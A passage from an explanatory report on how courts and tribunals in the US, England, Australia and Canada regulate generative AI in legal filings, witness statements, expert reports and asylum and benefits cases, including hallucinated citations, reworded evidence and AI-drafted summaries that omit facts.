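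The proposals are not yet in force. The committee has reopened them for comment until 12 January 2027, according to the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page. Even if the Supreme Court approves them, under California's rules the new wording could not by itself be grounds for discipline, because it is all in comments, which guide interpretation.

California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Carolino (2026) explains in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* that lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of AI output and must correct erroneous or hallucinated material. They may not file papers containing citations they have not personally verified, including citations from a colleague or an old brief. An earlier draft, described on the California Senate's *In The News* page, would also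 have required lawyers to remove biased content. Carolino does not list that duty, the part of the draft that came closest to addressing reframing, among those in the signed law.

### Ayinde

The leading English case on AI in court documents began when Frederick Ayinde, who was homeless, brought a judicial review (a challenge to the lawfulness of a public body's decision) because the London Borough of Haringey had not given him temporary accommodation. Haringey Law Centre acted for him and instructed a junior barrister, who drafted grounds that cited five cases that did not exist. The barrister also wrote that a section of the Housing Act 1996 required councils to house people during a review, although it only allows them to.

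The council's lawyers could not find the cases and asked for copies. The law centre dismissed the problems as cosmetic errors that it did not have to explain. At a hearing on 3 April 2025, the barrister told the judge that she kept a list of cases and had copied one of the citations from it. Mr Justice Ritchie (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, rejected that account but did not find that she had used AI. He held that she and the law centre had behaved improperly, unreasonably and negligently, and ordered each to pay £2,000 towards the council's wasted costs. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, notes that there is no accepted explanation of where the cases came from.

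Two senior judges then considered whether to begin contempt proceedings in Ayinde's case, together with a second case in which a man was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million. The High Court gave its judgment, *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank*, on 6 June 2025. The barrister in Ayinde's case denied using AI. The judges concluded that she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would meet the threshold for contempt. They did not begin proceedings, partly because she was very junior, had already faced public criticism and might not have had proper supervision. They referred her and the supervising solicitor to their regulators, and warned that their leniency was not a precedent.

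The court papers in the bank case contained 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. Many of the other cases did not contain the quotations attributed to them, did not support the argument or had nothing to do with it. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, who had used AI, and had not checked it. The judges found that this did not meet the threshold for contempt because he had not known the citations were false. They referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority as well. Because the contempt test depended on knowledge, it was easier on the lawyer who had checked nothing, and only his regulator could deal with that failure.

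The judges held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that this duty also binds lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. They expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure compliance, and said that courts would ask about those steps in future cases. These duties concern only legal research, so a solicitor could meet them and still file an AI-drafted account of a client's facts without checking it against the interview notes.

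### Penalties for misusing real sources

Courts in the United States have also punished lawyers who cited real cases but misquoted or misdescribed them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented, although most of the cases were real. He wrote the draft, had ChatGPT improve it and used other AI tools to check the new version for errors, but did not read it before filing. The judges held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation, and SB 574's citation rule closely follows that standard. The court also refused to award the opponent its legal fees, because its lawyers had not noticed the invented quotations either.

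Judge Wang's standing order on AI requires a certificate with every filing. In *Coomer v. Lindell* (2025), she fined two lawyers $3,000 each for a brief with nearly 30 defective citations. Some cited nonexistent cases, and others misquoted real decisions or credited them with principles they do not discuss. She imposed the fines under Rule 11, because a lawyer who had made a reasonable inquiry would not have misdescribed decisions like this. The Fifth Circuit decided in 2024 that it did not need an AI rule. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), it used its existing powers to fine a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 21 invented quotations or serious misrepresentations of law or fact. The court indicated that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid when the judges asked about the errors.

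Courts can also fine clients. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, the court fined the defendant as well as his lawyer, partly because the defendant appeared to have written some of the papers himself, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*. Professional discipline is also starting to extend beyond fake cases. Captain Compliance's *California Passes SB 574* reports that the State Bar has charged two lawyers over AI-related citations that were fake or irrelevant.

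The best precedent on selective quotation did not involve AI. In *Precision Specialty Metals v. United States* (2003), a government lawyer defending a missed deadline quoted earlier decisions but cut passages that hurt her argument. The Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a formal reprimand under Rule 11. It found the quotations misleading because of what she had removed, even though every word she quoted was real. *Golden Eagle* protected a lawyer who did not mention an adverse case, but a lawyer who quotes a case has to quote it fairly. The same reasoning could apply when an AI tool trims a quotation, since good faith alone is no defence under Rule 11.

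None of these courts penalised a lawyer because an AI draft left out something a client had said in an interview.

### The example report before a judge

Suppose the agency's lawyer attaches the example report to an urgent application to restrict the father's contact. The parents do not know about the hearing, and the lawyer has read the report but not the visit notes.

Model Rule 3.3(d) requires the lawyer to tell the judge all the material facts she knows. She does not know that the centre was closed, that the child said "scared" or that the mother attended 11 appointments, so she does not breach the rule by omitting them. The bar guidance clearly requires her to check the citations, but that check would remove only the invented study.

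The *Brink's Mat* standard leads to a different result. The notes are in the agency's own files, so proper inquiries would include reading them or asking the social worker what she had left out. Even though the lawyer acted in good faith, the court could cancel the order because the judge never heard why the father missed two sessions.

If the parents attend, that duty no longer applies. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's ban on misleading by omission still applies, but the regulator would have to decide whether a solicitor had misled anyone by passing on a social worker's signed report. The father could tell the judge about the closed centre himself, but he would have no reason to mention that his daughter is scared of him.

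## Limits on AI in witness statements and expert reports

Lawyers' professional duties apply to everything they file, but some courts limit AI more strictly in evidence than in legal argument. A judge can assess whether a brief cites the right cases and reasons soundly without knowing who or what drafted it. But a witness statement is useful only because a particular person describes what they saw or heard, and an expert report is useful because someone with the right training has formed an opinion and can defend it. If software supplied the account or the opinion, the judge may rely on something that nobody in the courtroom remembers or believes.

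Practice Direction 32, which predates generative AI, requires witness statements in English civil proceedings to be in the witness's own words if practicable. Since April 2021, Practice Direction 57AC has added stricter rules for trial statements in the Business and Property Courts, which hear most large commercial disputes. Under these rules, lawyers should avoid leading questions, record the interview as fully as possible and produce as few drafts as practicable, because memory is easy to alter. The witness certifies that the statement contains only her own recollection, in her own words, and that nobody encouraged her to include anything else. Her lawyer signs a separate certificate of compliance.

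Taylor Wessing's *AI's possible role in witness statement preparation* (2024) argues that AI drafting conflicts with these requirements because the software draws its style from many other writers and comes between the witness and the statement. That would be true even of a draft with no errors. But neither the witness's certificate nor the statement of truth would stop the driver from honestly signing a draft that left out his phone.

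### *R v Gibson*

A criminal case from September 2026 is the clearest example so far of AI reframing evidence in court. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to offences including grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade, and received 44 months in prison. The prosecution had relied on a victim personal statement, which explains how a crime affected the victim. According to *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026), a police officer produced the statement by uploading the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and asking for the most impactful statement possible. The officer quoted the sentencing guideline, asked for a text that would meet its higher category of harm, and said the aim was to make a judge "weep when reading".

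The statement drew on what the victim had actually said, but the Court of Appeal thought it read like an exercise in rhetoric or advocacy. The sentencing judge had apparently noticed this too, and relied on only two facts, that the attacker wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. Both were in the interview. The court therefore found that the statement had not lengthened the sentence, and rejected this ground of appeal. It still called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that nobody should rely on a statement prepared this way in any criminal case.

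In *Gibson*, the two facts that mattered would have passed a check for support, because the officer's instruction had changed the tone and emphasis. In the *JANUS* experiments, giving a model an institutional aim likewise altered its wording much more than its choice of facts. The court in *Gibson* could read the instruction, but without it the judges would have had only the statement's style to judge by.

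### New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, has one of the strictest rules on AI in evidence. Its Practice Note SC Gen 23, amended in January 2025 and in effect since 3 February 2025, prohibits using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references, or to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or otherwise rephrase a witness's evidence. Each of these documents must also state that generative AI was not used in this way. The example report diluted the child's evidence by changing "scared" to "uneasy".

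An expert needs the court's permission before using generative AI to draft any part of a report. If the court agrees, the expert must identify the parts that relied on AI and keep a record of how they used it, including the prompts. Lawyers may use AI to write submissions if they verify the citations themselves.

The practice note's definition of generative AI excludes software that only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes speech or helps with formatting. The note also allows lawyers to use generative AI to summarise documents and transcripts. These exceptions are sensible for most work, but they mean the note does not fully guard against omissions.

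AI-written evidence can hurt the person it is meant to help. In *DPP v Khan* (2024), a sentencing judge in the Australian Capital Territory gave little weight to a character reference from the offender's brother because it appeared to be AI-generated. A letter in the brother's own words, even a clumsy one, would probably have helped the offender more.

### The English proposals of 2026

In January 2025, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, set up a working group on AI in court documents. The group's February 2026 interim report proposed that lawyers declare that they had not used AI to generate the content of trial witness statements. CMS explains that generating content would include "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence, almost the same list as in New South Wales. The declaration would have supplemented Practice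 Direction 57AC.

Respondents to the Civil Justice Council's consultation worried that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Reed Smith's *A.I. believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* reports that by 30 June the Council had found a strong consensus that existing professional duties were enough for pleadings and skeleton arguments. But it remained undecided on witness statements. It was still considering whether disclosure would help the courts or merely complicate their work, according to Local Government Lawyer.

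The final report, dated 29 October 2026, recommends a declaration with different wording. A witness of fact, who testifies about what they know and not as an expert, would declare that no AI tool had generated or influenced the statement's "substantive content". Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) quotes the group's reason, which is to ensure that witnesses give evidence in their own words. The group also stressed that the declaration concerns the result of using AI and not the use itself, so a witness could use any tool that did not affect the substance.

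The final proposal differs from the interim one in three ways. First, the witness makes the declaration instead of the lawyer. Second, a general test of influence replaces the list of forbidden changes. Third, the need for a declaration depends on whether the signer is a witness of fact, so a solicitor who signs a statement to explain why a document is late, for example, would usually not need to make one.

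For common uses of AI, the table shows whether the signer could honestly declare, under each of the three wordings, that the tool had not been used in the forbidden way. Some of the answers are debatable.

| What the AI tool does | New South Wales | English interim proposal | English final proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling in the witness's own text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewords a sentence without changing its meaning | No | No | Probably |
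| Changes "scared" to "uneasy" | No | No | No, if the change counts as substantive |
| Drafts an accurate statement from the interview transcript | No | No | No |
| Summarises the interview, after which a solicitor writes the statement from the summary | Probably | Unclear | Probably not |
| Suggests questions for the interview | Probably | Probably | Unclear |

The interim wording deals better with reframing because it lists the changes that AI typically makes. A witness who reads "diluting" or "rephrasing" knows what to look for, but under the final wording she could accept "uneasy" and sincerely believe that the substance is the same. The final wording deals better with omissions. None of the five verbs in the interim list clearly describes leaving something out, yet a tool that selects the facts for a statement has influenced its content.

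The working group chose not to recommend declarations for statements of case, skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents. It also rejected a general duty for lawyers to name their AI tools and, according to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026), a requirement to ask the court's permission before using AI. It wants regulators to remain primarily responsible for lawyers' use of AI, with a new practice direction to explain the existing duties and sanctions. The Bar Council agreed that advocacy documents needed no new court rules.

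This division makes sense for a skeleton argument, because the opponent can look up the law it cites. It is less convincing for a statement of case, which usually draws on the same interview as the witness statement. If the driver's solicitor used AI to draft the defence and the draft left out the phone, the solicitor would not have to make a declaration.

The recommendations have no legal force unless the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the civil courts' rules, adopts them.

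### When AI only transcribes or summarises

Omissions are hardest to prevent when AI summarises the interview but doesn't draft the statement. A 90-minute interview with a witness, at about 150 words a minute, produces a transcript of about 13,500 words. A 3,000-word statement has room for about 22% of that, so somebody has to choose what to leave out. The AI may make most of those choices when it summarises the transcript, before the solicitor starts writing.

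The phone could disappear in the following way:

1. An AI note-taker records the interview and transcribes it correctly.
2. It produces a two-page summary that mentions the braking but not the phone.
3. The solicitor writes the statement from the summary, using the driver's phrases where possible.
4. The driver reads the statement, agrees that everything in it is true, and signs.

In New South Wales, the driver could probably make the required statement truthfully, because a person wrote his affidavit and the practice note allows AI summaries of transcripts. Under the final English wording, his declaration would probably be false, because the summary influenced the content. But he may not know that the summary exists, and the solicitor, who does know, would not be making the declaration. Requiring both of them to sign would solve this problem and fit Practice Direction 57AC, which already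 requires a certificate from each. The mention of the phone would still be missing unless one of them also went back to the transcript.

Transcription can also distort a witness's evidence. A tool that turns "I think he braked" into "he braked" removes the witness's doubt before drafting begins. The Civil Justice Council did not propose declarations for transcription or spell checking in its interim report. But *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports concerns that social workers' use of these tools is affecting the integrity of written documents. A lawyer can resolve a doubt about a transcript only if someone kept the recording.

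Dolan and Hill point out that lawyers may review a draft for completeness and suggest further matters for the witness to cover. That is close to a coverage check, but neither the practice note nor the English proposals require one.

### Objections to the declaration

Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' complaints that "influenced" is vague and could include even routine preparation and research. Legal Futures reports that the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, commenting earlier on the interim proposal, agreed that AI should not change the content or meaning of a statement but warned that the documents a witness relies on may themselves be AI-generated. For example, a patient might refresh her memory from a hospital note that an AI tool wrote, with no way of knowing.

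AI can also influence a statement long before anyone drafts it. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) reports on a complainant who had prepared for court with AI-generated documents. A witness who rehearses her account with a chatbot may later write her whole statement herself and still use phrases she picked up from the chatbot.

The vagueness is a defect, but a narrower word would have its own drawbacks. A ban on "generated" content alone would not cover suggested edits, just as Canada's disclosure notice does not. The rule committee could keep the general test and add the interim report's five verbs as examples, along with "leaving out". It could also limit the declaration to influence that the witness or her lawyer knows about after asking each other.

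Another objection is that lawyers have always reworded witnesses' accounts. This is true, and judges have complained about it. In *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* (2013), Mr Justice Briggs criticised a witness statement full of argument and commentary and struck out the abusive parts. A solicitor who changes "scared" to "uneasy" does the same harm as an AI model that makes the same change, yet under the English proposal the witness could still truthfully declare that AI had no influence. Dolan and Hill similarly think the real problem in *Gibson* was that the officer corrupted the evidence, and that AI was merely the means.

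This is a reason to enforce the own-words requirement against everyone, but a separate AI rule still has a purpose. A solicitor can remember why she changed a word and explain it if the court asks, and she risks her career if she distorts evidence. A model can rewrite a whole statement in seconds, and the person who asked may not notice which words have changed.

The declaration is also hard to verify because, as with undeclared AI use in Canada, a court is unlikely to detect a witness's AI use from the document alone. But unlike with briefs, the other side can question the author of a witness statement. A barrister can ask the witness what an unusual word means or why she chose it, and a witness caught lying in the declaration would lose credibility on everything else. This safeguard is much weaker in the many cases that settle before trial.

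The most serious objection to these limits is that AI can help people who write poorly or in a second language give a clearer and sometimes more accurate account than they could write alone. English procedure offers them two alternatives. Practice Direction 32 requires a statement in the witness's own language, and a party who relies on a foreign-language statement must file a translation that the translator has verified. A witness can also speak to a solicitor, who writes the statement down. Both options cost money, and a person without a lawyer may have neither. The working group asked the Council to urgently consider guidance for such litigants.

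For these witnesses, it may be better to allow AI help and require disclosure. Dolan and Hill suggest changing the statement of truth so that signers confirm either that the statement is their own and not produced by AI, or that they used AI to help. They note that House of Lords committees have recently adopted the second approach for written evidence. A witness with limited English could then get help without lying, and the judge could ask her to explain an important passage in her own words, through an interpreter if necessary.

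### Expert reports

Experts are allowed to use tools, so they need different rules from witnesses of fact, who have no method for the other side to test. An engineer can run a simulation and a doctor can search a database of studies, and the opinion is still their own if they understand the method and can defend it.

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal judge excluded an expert declaration that cited two academic articles that did not exist. Minnesota was defending a law against election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, and its attorney general had filed the declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. Hancock had drafted it with the help of GPT-4o. He said that the citations were a mistake and that his opinions were sound. Judge Laura Provinzino held that the false citations had destroyed his credibility, and she refused to let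 the state file a corrected declaration. She did not object to experts using AI for research, but suggested that the reasonable inquiry Rule 11 requires of lawyers may now include asking their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the result.

Hancock was an expert on the risk that caught him out. *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* (Mosby, 2026) warns experts against assuming that knowledge of their field will let them spot errors by eye. Familiarity may even make errors harder to spot, because an expert sees no reason to look up an invented article that fits what she already believes.

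The English working group recommended requiring experts to declare when AI had generated or influenced the substantive content of a report, with enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the group's deputy chair, explained the recommendation at a conference for expert witnesses in November 2026 (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). She expected the declaration to describe the method and confirm that the use of AI was appropriate. It would need to name the tool only in exceptional cases.

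Smith advised experts to tell the court and their solicitors about AI use now, without waiting for the rule, and to check when instructed whether confidentiality, intellectual property or regulatory requirements prevent it. Those who don't can expect searching questions in cross-examination. She saw the main danger as experts "outsourcing" their opinions to an AI agent and losing their independent judgment.

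The English disclosure rule would be cheaper than New South Wales's permission rule because nobody would need to apply to the court before the expert starts work. But a judge who considers an application in advance can prevent a bad use of AI. Under the English rule, the expert would declare the use of AI after writing the report, when one side has already paid for it, and excluding the evidence then may leave that side without an expert.

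Disclosure works well when the other side has the expert's sources. Earlier tests found that AI summaries of medical trials often broadened the conclusions. If an expert declares that she used AI to summarise the research, the opposing expert knows to read the original trials. The same is true of a claimant's 2,000 pages of medical records, which both sides usually have. The declaration would be more useful if it listed the records the expert had read in full, because the opponent could then concentrate on the rest.

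In the United States, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The public comment period ended on 16 February 2026.

Disclosure is less useful when the expert's main source is her own interviews. In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an independent social worker instructed as an expert had used Copilot in a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and a later addendum. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the evidence much weight. This kept the court from relying on a doubtful report but left the judge with less reliable information about the family. To find out what the drafts had left out, someone would have had to compare them with the social worker's notes or interview the family again.

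## Tribunals, benefits offices and people without lawyers

Each side in a large court case can usually afford to challenge the other's expert evidence, but someone appealing against a refused disability benefit may have a claim form, a few medical letters and no lawyer. A chatbot is an obvious source of help because it costs little and can turn notes in another language into fluent English. If its draft leaves out a fact, the person may lose their income or, in an asylum case, their protection from deportation.

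### Who finds the facts

Benefits offices and many tribunals have to find out the facts themselves, whereas in a civil court the parties choose the evidence and the judge decides between them. In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), four justices of the US Supreme Court described Social Security hearings as inquisitorial, because the judge must investigate the facts and develop the arguments on both sides. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions on matters including benefits and visas, considers the facts afresh. US immigration courts are more like ordinary courts. A government lawyer argues for deportation, and the person facing deportation may hire a lawyer but has no right to a free one.

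Most claimants have a representative by the time they reach a Social Security hearing, according to best-practice guidance from the Social Security Administration (2024), the US agency that pays retirement and disability benefits. The guidance does not cover people who give up after the first refusal.

A judge can bring out a missing fact by asking questions, but usually only if something in the file prompts them. Missing facts are harder to add later. A federal court reviewing a Social Security denial works from the agency's record and sends a case back for new evidence only if the evidence is material and the claimant had a good reason for not producing it earlier.

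### How a lost detail hurts the person who filed

Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit in England and Wales, gives claimants points for what they cannot do. Someone who can walk more than 50 metres but no more than 200 scores 4 points for moving around. Someone who can walk no more than 20 metres scores 12. A mobility payment requires at least 8 points, and the higher rate requires 12. If a claimant's ability varies, the score depends on what she can do on more than half of days.

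Suppose a claimant types, "On a good day I can get to the shop, 150 metres away, but I have maybe two of those a week. Otherwise I can't get past the gate." Her gate is 10 metres from the door. She asks a chatbot to make this sound more professional, and it writes that she can walk 150 metres to her local shop but finds this difficult on bad days. The draft omits how often she has good days and changes "can't get past the gate" to difficulty reaching the shop. By her own account, she scores 12 points and gets the higher rate, but an official who relies on the chatbot's version could give her 4 points and no mobility payment.

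In an asylum case, a changed detail can also damage the applicant's credibility. Applicants usually tell their story several times, such as on a form, in an interview and at a hearing, and officials compare the versions. Under US law, an immigration judge may disbelieve an applicant because of any inconsistency, even one not central to the claim. Suppose a woman remembers that men took her brother "in the spring, maybe April", and an AI draft gives the date as 3 April. When she cannot confirm the date at her hearing, she appears to have changed her story. If the draft also leaves out that the men beat her, she appears to have added the beating later.

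Courts have placed some limits on this reasoning. In *Hong Fei Gao v. Sessions* (2018), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered asylum applications that left out medical treatment the applicants later described. It held that the weight of an omission depends on whether the person would reasonably have been expected to mention the fact in that document. This rule protects someone who wrote a short, clumsy statement better than someone who filed a long, fluent one, because readers expect a detailed account to include serious events such as a beating.

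Applicants also cannot easily disown the draft. Under US regulations, signing an asylum application creates a presumption that the applicant knows its contents, even if a chatbot wrote it in a language she reads badly. A judge who finds a discrepancy does not normally know whether software caused it, so written decisions are unlikely to show how often it does.

AI wording may also make officials doubt a true account. Western Standard, a Canadian news site, cites a Globe and Mail report that Canadian immigration officials have found applicants using AI to generate false narratives. An official who has read several of these may be less willing to believe the next statement that sounds similar.

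Claimants are better placed than lawyers or social workers to notice that a draft leaves out a fact, because the source is their own memory. But they may not know that the fact matters legally, and some cannot read the draft.

### What each body requires

The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs the US immigration courts, neither prohibits generative AI nor requires parties to disclose its use, according to its policy memorandum (EOIR, 2025). Individual judges and courts may adopt their own orders, subject to management approval. The memorandum warns lawyers that invented or erroneous AI content may lead to discipline, including for offering false evidence "knowingly or with reckless disregard". It also cites existing rules against incompetent work, undisclosed adverse authority and boilerplate filings that ignore the facts of a client's case. The boilerplate rule comes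 closest to addressing omissions, but it applies only to lawyers and other representatives who file such papers repeatedly. EOIR tells everyone else only to confirm the accuracy of citations, research and drafting.

The Immigration and Asylum Chamber of the UK's Upper Tribunal hears immigration appeals and judicial reviews. In *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025), its judges warned about AI-fabricated judgments. Fictitious authorities nevertheless became considerably more common in the second half of 2025, according to the tribunal's decision in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where "UK" refers to an anonymous appellant.

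That decision covers two cases. In one, an immigration adviser had cited a nonexistent decision, *Horleston*, which he thought he had probably got from Google's AI search. When the judges asked Google's AI about *Horleston*, it gave them different panels of judges for the case. In the other, a solicitor had let his brother draft the grounds for a judicial review and had not checked them. The tribunal referred him to his regulator because four authorities were wrong. "It matters not how such citation errors come about," the judges wrote, and they considered a careless supervisor likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check his own work.

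The adviser in the first case also admitted using ChatGPT to summarise Home Office decision letters for clients. The judges objected because this disclosed confidential information. A summary can also leave out a reason for refusal. The client may then never answer that reason, and the tribunal will see only that the appeal ignores it.

The Upper Tribunal responded to the rise in fictitious cases by changing its claim form. In the July 2026 version of *Application for judicial review* (2026), a legal representative must certify that every authority exists, can be found from its citation and supports the point. Applicants without a lawyer do not certify authorities. They sign a statement that the facts are "true and complete", and a representative signs that the client believes the same. The word "complete" predates the AI changes and does not appear in the ordinary English statement of truth.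 The form does not explain what it means, and an honest applicant could sign without realising that a fact is missing.

Australia's rule is the most thorough of the five. The Administrative Review Tribunal (2026) issued a practice direction in August that applies to parties, representatives, witnesses and the friends or relatives who support them. It defines verification as "independently checking" AI-assisted material against "the relevant facts, evidence, legal authorities, or other source material". Users must check, among other things, that chronologies are accurate and that research comes from a source someone can locate. They may not rely only on an AI tool to verify its own output, though the wording would allow them to rely on a different tool. They must disclose some uses in evidence, such as translating a witness statement or summarising information that a witness relies on, and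 the tribunal can ask for disclosure in other situations.

Under this direction, the social worker in the example report would have to compare the draft with her notes, which should lead her to remove the invented study and correct the mother's attendance from 7 appointments to 11. The direction also forbids using AI to "make up, exaggerate, change, or add to" a person's evidence, which should prevent "scared" from becoming "uneasy". The reason for the father's absences would probably still be missing, because verification starts from the AI-assisted material and the list of forbidden changes does not mention omissions.

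The consequences suit people without lawyers. The tribunal can ask for a correction or an explanation, require more evidence, or give the material less weight. It will usually deal with a representative's misconduct after deciding the case, so the client does not suffer for it. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *Checklist for using Generative AI in Tribunal Proceedings* (2026) restates the duties as questions for users. The Tenants' Union of NSW's *NCAT's procedural direction about Generative AI* (2026) explains that NCAT, a separate tribunal in New South Wales, restricts AI in evidence more heavily, following the state's Supreme Court.

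Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board decides refugee claims. Since 7 September 2026, its *Practice notice* (2026) has prohibited parties from using AI to draft a claim narrative, affidavit or witness statement, or to "rewrite a person's story". Parties may use spelling and grammar tools if these make no material changes. In other documents, they must declare text that AI created or materially changed and name the person who verified it. They must always disclose AI transcription and translation.

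The Canadian rule would have stopped the chatbot from inventing the date 3 April or leaving out the beating, but a claimant who writes her statement alone could still forget to mention the beating.

The Social Security Administration does not appear to have a rule on AI-drafted filings. Its *Representation of Claimants*, a recent update to the procedure for reporting misconduct by representatives, does not mention AI. The agency's older rules still require claimants to disclose all the evidence they know of that relates to whether they are disabled, including evidence against them. Representatives must not knowingly present misleading statements about material facts. They must also disclose if someone working for them drafted a medical opinion, but that rule was not written for a doctor who asks a chatbot to draft one.

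AI errors in Social Security cases may therefore come to light only in federal court. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Arizona described a lawyer's opening brief as "replete with citation-related deficiencies". Cronkite News (2025) reported that 12 of the 19 cases it cited were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported", and that the judge sanctioned the lawyer.

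| Body | Disclosure of AI use | What filers must check | AI in a person's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| US immigration courts | Only if a judge or local court requires it | Citations, research and drafting | No specific limit |
| UK Upper Tribunal, judicial review form | Not on the form | Lawyers: authorities. Everyone: facts are true and complete | No limit on the form |
| Australian Administrative Review Tribunal | For some evidence, or on request | AI-assisted material, against facts, evidence and law | AI must not make up, exaggerate, change or add to it |
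| Canadian Immigration and Refugee Board | For text AI created or materially changed | AI content and legal authorities | AI must not draft or rewrite it |
| US Social Security Administration | No apparent AI rule | General duties on evidence | No apparent AI rule |

### When the agency uses AI on the same case

The Home Office uses a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation to summarise interview transcripts for the officials who decide asylum claims in the UK. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots held in 2024. Officials with a summary took 23 minutes less on average to review transcripts than a comparison group did, a saving of 32%. Specialists checked every summary first and excluded the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information.

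The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions. But the specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so the pilot could not show what an official would do with a bad one. In a survey with 26 responses, 23% of users (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought the summaries gave them the right amount of information. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple.

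The tool went into operation for live cases on 27 April 2026, according to a parliamentary answer by the minister, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*. Most of what is known about its accuracy since then comes from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed. In a second stage, 30 of 56 summaries failed.

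Those 30 are 15% of the sample. This is a fairer figure to compare with the pilot's 9% because a second reviewer confirmed the 30 cases, but the comparison is still rough, since the Home Office may not have used the same standard both times. The Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked 0.3% of summaries, assuming about 70,000 cases over four months. The tool started at the end of April, so three months is more realistic, which gives about 0.4%.

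The failure rate for the Home Office's AI summaries of asylum interviews may understate omissions because of how the specialists mark them. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the Home Office's explanation of its marking form, which has five criteria. One of them, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. But a summary fails only if the specialist finds it useless for getting to know the case or scores it 2 or lower for factual consistency. A summary that leaves out the main reason a claimant fears going home could therefore pass if everything in it is true and the specialist still finds it helpful. A sensible specialist might well fail it, but the form does not require it.

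The Home Office's main defence is that officials must read all the evidence before deciding. Its spokesperson said that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript. That was a 32% saving, so the average review took about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. Officials may read faster once they know the outline of a case, but they may also skim the parts that the summary does not mention. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, add that officials do not have to check the summary against the transcript. An official could therefore read both documents without comparing them.

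Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they cannot see or correct the summary, and nobody tells them that AI produced it. A legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group concludes that the tool is probably unlawful, partly for this reason. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the opinion could help applicants to challenge decisions. Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspectorate has asked the Open Rights Group for more information as the inspectorate plans next year's inspections.

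When both sides of a case use AI, their documents can contradict each other without either side intending it. Suppose a claimant describes a beating in her interview and again in a statement written with a chatbot. If the Home Office's AI summary of the interview omits the beating, an official who relies on the summary may think she added it later, and only the interview transcript would show that she gave the same account both times.

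Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that UK immigration judges have had training on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot that can outline cases and point out omissions. By contrast, the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's internal policies prohibit staff from using AI to prepare or decide cases, according to its *IRB issues new practice notice on the use of AI*.

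Benefits assessments carry a similar risk if the assessor uses AI to write up an interview. The claimant with two good days a week could describe them accurately and find only "walks 150 metres" in the report. The closest measurements come from the medical notes discussed earlier, in which omissions produced more than three times as many major errors as unsupported sentences. But a claimant for Personal Independence Payment can ask for a copy of the assessor's report and dispute it, so she has a better chance of finding the error than an asylum seeker has. Software can also affect an assessment without writing it. The Social Security Administration has used a tool called IMAGEN to help staff find relevant passages in medical records, and any passage they miss can't influence the decision.

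### Rules for people without lawyers

People without lawyers account for more than half of the entries in Charlotin's database of fake-citation cases, so rules enforced through professional discipline cannot address much of the problem. The figure doesn't show that they are more careless than lawyers, because the database does not count filings without errors.

Many people without lawyers have no other help, which is the case for leaving them free to use AI. A refugee claimant with a lawyer can describe what happened and have the lawyer write it up, but under the Canadian rule a claimant without one has to write the narrative herself. She may write in her own language and use AI to translate it, but the board also requires a declaration from a human translator, which may cost money. A total ban on AI would leave people who cannot pay for human help even worse off.

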